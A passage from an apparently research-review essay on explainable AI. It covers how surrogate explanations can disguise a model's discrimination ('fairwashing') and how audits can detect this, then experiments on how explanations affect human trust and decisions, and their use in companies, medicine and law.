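A surrogate can have high fidelity and a much smaller gap than the black box because changing a few predictions can shrink the gap a lot. Suppose a black box predicts a high income for 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 0.13. A surrogate that matches it for all the women but predicts a low income for 36 of those 150 men has a gap of 0.058 and still matches the black box for 964 of the 1,000 people. A short rule list can't change the predictions for only those 36 men, so the real fidelity was lower.

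The census result is convincing. The result for reoffending is much weaker, because the rule list mispredicted the black box's decision in one case out of four, and the complainants could point to those cases. In both scenarios, the complainants can also pool the decisions they received and calculate the black box's gap themselves, without the rule list.

An auditor who examined only the rule lists would have found little cause for concern. Aïvodji and colleagues used a tool to rank features by their importance to each model. On the census data, being male ranked second in the black box and last in the rule list. On the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

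They also considered people who complain individually. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, they found a rule list that gave the same answer and showed no gap between men and women with similar records. This was easier to achieve than the first result, because the list had to agree with the model only about the woman herself. It could be wrong about everyone similar to her, and she would have no way of knowing.

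### Why one explanation can't expose a lie

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that a person who receives an explanation of a company's decision can't tell from that explanation alone whether it gives the real reason. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives each of them another reason, such as their white shoes. The customer can check that his shoes are white and that a ban on white shoes would keep him out, but not whether the bouncer applies the ban to anyone else.

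The proof uses the set of all possible yes-or-no rules based only on permitted features. For any one customer, half of these rules give yes and half give no, so half would produce the company's decision, whatever its real reason. The company can present one of them in place of the real reason, even though Le Merrer and Trédan require the explanation to be true of the customer and consistent with the decision.

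Two customers are better placed than one to detect a false explanation. If one is turned away for wearing white shoes and the other gets in wearing them, the shoes weren't the real reason. In general, if two people have the same permitted features but receive different decisions, the model must be using a forbidden feature. Every model that uses one has at least one such pair.

It is hard to find a pair of applicants who differ only in forbidden features but receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. They swapped these values among 50 applicants and checked whether the decisions changed. Swapping all four features changed 4.25 percent of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent.

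If each pair has a probability p of revealing the problem, the probability that none of n pairs reveals it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that, to be 99 percent confident of detecting it, a user would need 160 pairs for all four features and 2,555 for sex and marital status. Those figures correspond to 99.9 percent confidence, and 99 percent would require only about 106 and 1,700 pairs.

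That is still far more queries than a rejected applicant could make, and a company can limit how many it accepts. A regulator or a consumer group could make that many. Revealing pairs were rare in this experiment because the networks were ordinary and depended little on the forbidden features. Testers should find a pair sooner if a model discriminates more heavily.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

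A company can deceive people without saying anything false by choosing among several technically correct explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, showed how much these can differ by applying several counterfactual methods to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed almost everything, including sex.

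At least one popular program lets the user choose which features may appear in an explanation, so a lender that leaves out sex will never see or send an explanation that mentions it. A lender might do this to hide that sex affects its decisions, but an honest lender might choose the same setting because customers can't act on advice to change their sex. Only the motive differs.

Goethals and colleagues describe other motives for manipulating explanations. A recruiter could tell an applicant that knowing a certain programming language would have got her an interview, then show her an advertisement for a course. A company could also discriminate through its explanations while its model treats everyone alike, so an audit of the model would find nothing wrong. For example, it might give applicants it likes small, practical suggestions and tell the others to double their income.

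These scenarios are hypothetical, but a company could carry them out without technical skill and without changing the model. To take the choice of explanation away from companies, Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which methods companies should use, with independent auditors to check them. In the meantime, they would require companies to disclose their method and its settings. Disclosure would make it harder to change methods from one customer to the next, though a company could still choose a convenient method at the start and disclose it.

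### Why fidelity doesn't reveal fairwashing

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether a dishonest surrogate fits the black box noticeably worse than an honest one, as an auditor might hope. The 74.8 percent in the first experiment on reoffending had given some reason to think it would. The tests covered four datasets, four types of black box and four definitions of unfairness.

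They looked for surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the black box. Logistic regressions that met this limit had a fidelity above 92 percent on census income, 96 percent on bank marketing, 90 percent on credit card defaults and 81 percent on ProPublica's data. Honest surrogates had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit card result means little because the black boxes had hardly any unfairness to hide: the gap between men and women in their predictions was 0.03 or less. On ProPublica's data, the gap between black and white defendants was at least 0.24, but the surrogates could disagree with the black box about almost one defendant in five.

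Two other checks also failed. The first was to test the surrogate on people the company hadn't prepared for, but the surrogates did about as well on new people as on the original group. The second was to see whether the old explanation still fitted after the company updated its model. On the census data, a surrogate that matched a neural network in 95 percent of cases matched three other types of model in 93 to 95 percent. The surrogates pass both checks because they are ordinary, well-fitted models that happen to be fairer than the one they describe.

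Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the opportunity for fairwashing instead. An auditor sets a minimum fidelity, say 95 percent, and finds the fairest surrogate that reaches it. If that surrogate is about as unfair as the black box, the company has no opportunity to fairwash. If it is much fairer, the company could have misled people, though this doesn't show that it did. By this measure, the opportunity was greater on the census data than on ProPublica's, which matches the fidelity figures.

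The calculation needs the black box's predictions for a large group of people. An auditor who has those predictions can measure the gap directly, so the method is more useful for deciding when to distrust surrogates than for catching a particular company.

### Defenses and audits

The disguise that Slack and colleagues used is easier to detect, because the model has to give unusual answers for the altered copies. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare a model's answer for each copy with its answers for the most similar real people. If the answers for copies differ from those for similar people much more often than the answers for real people do, the model is probably disguised.

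They tested this on the three datasets from the original experiments and gave each model a suspicion score. With SHAP, honest models scored 0.00 or less and disguised models scored at least 0.12. With LIME, disguised models also scored at least 0.12, but honest models scored up to 0.11 because LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an honest model behaves oddly on them. With either method, some threshold would catch every disguised model without a false alarm, but for LIME it would have to fall between 0.11 and 0.12, and a real auditor would have to choose it without seeing these results.

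The same idea can repair an explanation. When Carmichael and Scheirer discarded the copies with suspicious answers, race reappeared as an important feature. They note that the auditor needs realistic data, which may be expensive to collect, and has to spread out the queries to avoid alerting the company. They also didn't study a company that uses the disguise only occasionally.

Other researchers have changed LIME or SHAP to generate more realistic copies. This should help, but it brings SHAP closer to the version that infers missing features. An auditor using that version could wrongly accuse a company of using race.

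Chauhan and colleagues tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination exposed race over a wider range of conditions than either method alone. But the disguises they tested were designed to fool LIME or SHAP individually, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. A developer could also hide race from the combination by getting its score down to zero in either method, since the product would then be zero too.

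Recent work has moved from explanations to checking a company's answers against other information. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* formalizes audits that use what the auditor already knows. It warns against accepting a company's own sample of decisions as proof of fairness, because the company can choose decisions that make it look fair.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can compare the company's answers with a trusted source that is sometimes wrong. If the source is wrong 10 percent of the time, an honest company's answers will differ from it in about 10 of 100 checks. A company that falsifies a fifth of its answers will differ in about

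100 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 26

checks, which the auditor would notice. A company that falsifies 2 percent will differ in about 12, which could easily be chance. Small manipulations therefore require a better source or many more checks.

A company may also need only a small manipulation to pass an audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines audits of language models that involve several participants, one of them dishonest. If the audit tolerates a fairness gap of 0.05, the dishonest participant has to shift the result by just over 0.01 when the true gap is 0.06, but by more than 0.25 when it is 0.30. The paper concludes that a model is easier to fairwash the closer it is to being fair, which is somewhat reassuring because the worst discrimination is the hardest to hide.

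### Has any company done it?

None of these works documents a company that faked or selected explanations to hide discrimination. The researchers built the misleading models themselves, usually training them on public datasets, and the companies in their scenarios are imaginary.

The nearest real case is a button that Facebook added to its advertisements to tell users why they were seeing them. Athanasios Andreou and colleagues studied these explanations and found that they are "incomplete and can be misleading", as Le Merrer and Trédan report. Andreou and colleagues suspected that a malicious company could use such gaps to hide its real reasons. They did not show that Facebook had done so, and an explanation can be incomplete because someone wanted to keep it short.

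A successful deception would be hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that companies are honest, though it isn't evidence that they are dishonest. Many companies also have little need for fake explanations. Northpointe never had to disguise COMPAS because it could keep the formula secret. Companies would be more tempted if they had to explain their decisions, but whether the law requires this is still unsettled. A fake explanation also has to convince people, and Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested this with human participants in separate work.

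The demonstrations matter most when the company and the person asking have opposing interests. A developer who uses LIME to find faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, so Slack and colleagues' experiment doesn't affect her, although LIME may still mislead her by accident. But if a bank accused of discrimination offers a SHAP chart in which race scores zero, the chart is poor evidence, because a model that discriminates by race could have produced the same one. To prove that the bank had cheated, an investigator would need the model that made the decisions, the explanations that customers received, and probably internal messages about why the bank chose those explanations.

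## Experiments on what explanations do to people

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested a misleading explanation on law students, and it persuaded nearly everyone who saw it. Other experiments from around the same time tested whether explanations not designed to mislead help people predict a model's output, notice its mistakes or make better decisions. Most found small benefits or none, and some found harm.

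### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a dataset of bail outcomes and asked which ones a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted a model to consider prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two features. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it. The researchers also fitted three surrogate models to it.

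Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
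| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper's best-known figure is that students who saw the most misleading surrogate (bottom row) were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw the classifier itself (top row). The ratio is very imprecise because only about ten students saw each version. The 9.1 percent is one student out of eleven, and a second "yes" in that group would have cut the ratio to about five. But the gap between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

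Hardly any of the students trusted the model when the surrogate mentioned race, so they weren't gullible about explanations in general. They judged the model by a sensible standard, but the information they relied on was false. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. Users want the model to use x₁ and object to x₂. The black box outputs yes when x₂ is at least zero, but according to the explanation, it does so when x₁ is at least zero. The two agree in every case, yet the explanation leaves out the feature that users object to. The reverse happens in Rudin's example, where the surrogate uses race but the model it explains uses prior arrests.

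A second theorem covers features that are closely but not perfectly related. A misleading explanation exists if

e + 2r + a ≤ the largest error that users will accept

Here e is the error of the best unrestricted explanation, r is how often the black box disagrees with the closest model that uses only acceptable features, and a is the extra error from restricting that model's explanation to acceptable features as well. If each is 1 percent, the total is 4 percent, so even users who insist on 95 percent fidelity can be misled. Both theorems assume that users judge a model by which features its explanation mentions, and the experiment suggests that these students did.

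Six other students could ask for separate explanations of how the model treated different races and genders, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument for dialogue. A company that wanted to hide how its model treats these groups would be unlikely to offer such a tool.

Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists, too, misused explanation tools. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model too much when they decide whether to deploy it. That evidence comes from people's own ratings of their trust, so it doesn't measure how much worse their decisions became.

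### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations improve simulatability. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000.

In one test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, students saw a case with the model's output and had to predict the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer. Students never saw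 explanations for the cases they had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which would have given the answer away.

Only two of the results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on census records by about 11 percentage points, from about 71 percent. A method that compares each case with a typical past case raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. The true effect of LIME could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The study made twenty such comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. Three other approaches, including one that combined all the explanations, had no clear effect, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

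One failure shows what was missing. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for words that are enough to fix a prediction, gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review began "A teary film", so Anchor's explanation no longer applied, and students had to guess. (The model changed its answer to negative.)

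Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether the students answered correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points.

The form of an explanation may matter as much as the method behind it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that varied hand-written sets of rules. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed.

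Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people needed, while each newly defined concept added about six. Repeating a term across several lines made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out each time than when it was named and defined separately. A short set of rules full of new terms can therefore take longer to use than a long one, which is a problem for researchers who measure interpretability by counting lines.

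None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. They had also excluded most of the 900 people they recruited, mainly for failing practice questions, so the results come from 367 people who could already do the task.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that being able to predict a model can make people worse at noticing when it is wrong, even though such predictability is useful partly because it should help them notice. In four experiments, published together in 2021, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a linear model.

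In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

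People who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at predicting the model's output, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on average the model was more accurate than the people using it.

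The last apartments were unusual. The researchers had invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few people lived there, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who could see the formula did worst.

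A second experiment with 750 people got the same results after the researchers divided the prices by ten, so unfamiliar New York prices weren't the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. This experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

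Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway towards the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the simple, visible model as to the complicated, hidden one. They also gave the hidden model about the same weight when told it was a human expert.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the formula. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of 800 participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model, as before. With the warning, the formula had no significant effect. This supports the researchers' suspicion, though the formula had only two features, which is not much information to take in. Perhaps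 people also found the price more convincing when they could see how the model had added it up.

The result counts against assuming that an interpretable model is safer in use. Rudin argued that people could more easily find faults in a model they could read, and in a sense the researchers supported her, since they designed the strange apartments after seeing from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. But the formula didn't help people who were pricing one apartment after another rather than looking for faults in the model. The experiments also compared a visible formula with no explanation, so they can't show whether a black box with LIME would have done better.

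Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until users ask for it, having them make their own estimate first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The red warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a hospital would need a system that could recognize unusual patients.

### People and AI deciding together

Several earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. Anything that made people follow its advice more often would have improved their results, but the AI would have done even better alone.

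| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge 50 beer reviews, judge 50 book reviews or answer 20 questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that influenced the AI's answer. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments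 based on a test preparation book. On the reviews, people earned a bonus for high accuracy, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88 percent, not significantly different from 89. The other two tasks followed the same pattern, and explanations written by a person did no better than LIME's.

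Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, a change the averages don't show. Accepting more wrong answers, called overreliance, can cancel out the benefit of accepting more right ones. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation made people 2 percentage points more accurate on those and 10 points less accurate on the other eight, the gain and the loss would be almost equal.

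Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its main explanation were about 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. People easily noticed most of these mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught participants to be careful.

When the AI was unsure, the researchers also tried showing people the case for its second most likely answer. This made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice but no more accurate, because rejecting a wrong answer isn't enough to find the right one. Participants liked explanations written by a person. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

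Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people like and what helps them. In their experiments, a simulated AI judged whether a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat, and was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, they trusted and preferred the pictures. When people had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help, they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the pictures. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see when pictures of fries appear next to the churros. A researcher who chose the explanation these users said they trusted more would have picked the worse one for catching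 errors.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that the results differ between the tasks because people have to pay attention to an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can ignore them when making a decision. People often do ignore them, since checking takes effort. Even asking participants to think aloud may make them try harder than they normally would. This is a problem for tests like Hase and Bansal's, which can show what people are able to learn from an explanation but not whether they will make the effort to learn it.

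### Reviews and newer experiments

Later reviews mostly agree with Bansal and colleagues. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles on tasks where each decision is right or wrong. Haag excluded studies in which people only predicted what a model would do. Effects are reported in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means five points.

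| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

On that scale, the AI and its explanations together add about five points, of which the explanations account for less than one. This may overstate their contribution, because the effect of explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

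Much of the variation between studies in Haag's data came from five unusual results. Without them, the effects in the remaining studies were largely consistent, at about 0.10. The data therefore give only limited support to the idea that an average near zero hides large benefits in some settings and large harms in others.

Explanations seem to do more for trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) analyzed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. More trust is useful when people would otherwise ignore good advice, but Lakkaraju and Bastani's students show why it can't be the goal. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed user studies of saliency maps and found that results depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations.

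Some experiments did find a worthwhile benefit. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the radiologists mentioned earlier found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps. A saliency map can help with a task like this by directing a radiologist's attention to a spot to examine, whereas a score for a defendant's age gives a judge nothing comparable to check.

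Explanations can also reduce overreliance. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites a study that found this by treating people as weighing the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. The review also notes that the effect depends on how much people know about the subject. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers have concentrated on people who follow bad advice and neglected those who reject good advice. To measure both, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI in each case.

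CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), the research group's summary of its own study, reports that combining different kinds of explanation may work better than using one. The students in Hase and Bansal's study got no clear benefit from a combination, so this probably depends on the task. CG3HCI also found that showing the AI's confidence can guide how much people rely on it, provided the figure is accurate. Bansal and colleagues had found that showing only the AI's confidence was enough for people and AI to perform better together than either did alone, and a confidence figure is much easier to read than an explanation.

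### From crowd workers to judges and doctors

Most participants in the older experiments did short online tasks for small payments, spending about 17 seconds on a review and about a minute on a law school question. Such experiments can refute a general claim, for example that people who can see a model's formula will notice its mistakes. Anyone who still expects judges to notice them needs a reason to think judges are different. The experiments can't show how often a judge would miss a mistake, or how much harm would follow.

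Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say their results might not hold for experts or in fields like medicine and law. Professionals might do better than crowd workers because they know far more about their subject and have more to lose by being careless. But Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

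In some ways, the experiments made it easier to catch the AI's mistakes than it would be at work. The AI was wrong on about a sixth of the reviews, a quarter of the meals and a third of the law school questions, so people had reason to stay alert. Someone who uses a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases may stop checking for mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also told people after every review whether their answer was right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. By contrast, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have come to court.

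## Explanations in companies, hospitals and courts

An explanation can help or mislead a borrower only if the borrower sees it. Around 2019, few companies showed explanations to the people their models affected. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) and found that most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model.

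### Explanations for engineers

About thirty of the interviewees worked at organizations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for the industry. Half of these interviewees were researchers or engineers, a third were executives and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The other twenty or so were data scientists who didn't use explanations yet. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led those interviews.

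The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers received five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received the other three. None went to customers. One insurance company wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium.

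Engineers benefited more from explanations. One company found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. This fault was easy to recognize on a heat map, like the reliance on snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf pictures. But the company had no way to combine the heat maps from 100 million video frames into an account of the whole model.

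The way organizations judged explanations is more worrying, because they generally treated the opinion of experts in the field as the right answer. A firm that explains credit models had risk analysts check that the model used the same features a person would, and found LIME's explanations counterintuitive. But a surprising explanation may correctly describe a faulty model, so a firm that prefers unsurprising ones is selecting for plausibility. In three of the eight examples, the test was completeness, which SHAP scores could hardly fail because they are complete by definition.

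The credit firm's explanations could also show customers what percentage of a decision each feature accounted for. In the refused-loan example, the sizes of the five SHAP scores add up to 17, and missed payments contribute 6. The woman would learn that her missed payments accounted for 35 percent of the decision, but not that $400 more income would have got her the loan. The firm wasn't showing these explanations to customers yet.

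Organizations kept explanations internal for several reasons. They wanted experts to check the explanations first, in case the model had picked up an accidental correlation. Three organizations mentioned privacy, since an explanation can reveal something about the training data. Many organizations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One researcher said management strongly promoted them, though they sometimes became a formality.

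These interviews can't show how common any of this was. Members of the Partnership on AI are probably more interested in explanations than most companies are, and with so many engineers in the sample, the answers will mostly describe what engineers do. The interviews included no borrowers or patients. Interviews are good evidence of why a company doesn't share its explanations, but poor evidence of whether those explanations are faithful, because the people using them may not know.

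Newer evidence is limited, but it suggests that little has changed. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026), a study of health apps, still describes LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as methods designed mainly for developers and data scientists. That description is a judgment about the literature rather than a new count of who receives explanations.

### False reassurance in medicine

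By 2021, lawmakers were moving toward requiring explanations for black-box medical software. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that such a requirement would do more harm than good. They wrote that a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. People also like to fit such explanations into a story, and medicine has a long history of treatments that doctors believed in and later found useless or harmful.

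Some evidence supports this worry. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or contained no information.

Babic and colleagues also thought a legal requirement would force developers to avoid models that no simple formula can approximate, even though those may be the best ones for reading scans or genetic data. They thought explanations wouldn't make it much easier to assign blame after a mistake either, because modern systems often contain several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

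They wanted regulators to ask for clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. Companies had brought most AI devices to the United States market by showing only that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a trial. Like London, they pointed out that doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. They also suggested letting doctors change the inputs and see what the system does, which is close to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

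Babic and colleagues made an exception for decisions about who gets scarce treatment. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, patients are owed clear rules, and an interpretable model may be the right choice even if it is less accurate. Rudin's proposed ban did not require accepting a less accurate model.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that doctors making decisions about individual patients should rely on thorough validation of a model in many different populations, rather than on explanations of its output. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on a chest X-ray, but the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. The doctor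 has to guess, and will probably assume that the model used the same features a doctor would. They accepted explanations as a way to examine a model's general behavior.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this problem mostly concerns images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, but a patient's glucose level does, and a doctor who is told that a prediction depended on it can consider whether that makes sense. This reply is only half convincing, because the doctor can judge whether glucose should matter but not whether it did. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students also saw features with clear meanings, and the explanation still misled them.

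Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive about validation. They argue that a hospital can use both trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Even a good trial result shows only how often a system is right, so a doctor still has to judge whether it is right about a particular patient.

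Cinà and colleagues compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse without anyone concluding that statistics should abandon them. But a p-value has an exact definition, so a statistician can show that someone has misread it. They concede that explanations have no such agreed standard.

Hatherley and colleagues would address overreliance by changing how doctors use the system, for instance by making them wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before seeing its advice. They would also supplement post-hoc explanations with information about who built the system, how well it performs and what the developers did to avoid bias, though that information would be equally useful without the post-hoc explanations.

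The critics' concern has since become fairly common in the field. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, their introduction to a collection of 15 papers, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn that an explanation can be persuasive yet provide little evidence that a prediction is reliable.

### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators' guidance is closer to the view of Babic and colleagues than to that of the lawmakers they criticized. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on principles for telling people about medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends describing how a device reaches its output when this information is "available and easily understood". It also recommends disclosing many other things,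 including performance, known biases, confidence intervals and patient groups poorly represented in the data. The principles are advice and don't require companies to explain individual predictions.

Explanation matters more for software that only advises clinicians. US law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Another excludes software that analyzes medical images, so a program that analyzes X-rays still counts as a device, however well it explains its results.

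According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the review condition by stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. A doctor could learn all of this and still not know why the software recommended a particular drug, so a post-hoc explanation is not the obvious way to meet the condition. The condition also concerns what the developer intends clinicians to do, and Bansal and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that busy clinicians will do it.

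### The dispute over European law

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would in effect create a right to explanation. Their paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, appeared in a magazine in 2017. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them.

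Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. The invented lender would give the general kind by telling all applicants that it considers income and missed payments, and the particular kind by telling the woman that her two missed payments lowered her score by 12 points. Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation's binding articles guaranteed only the general kind. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation without creating rights. The relevant rules also cover only decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might avoid them by having an employee approve each decision.

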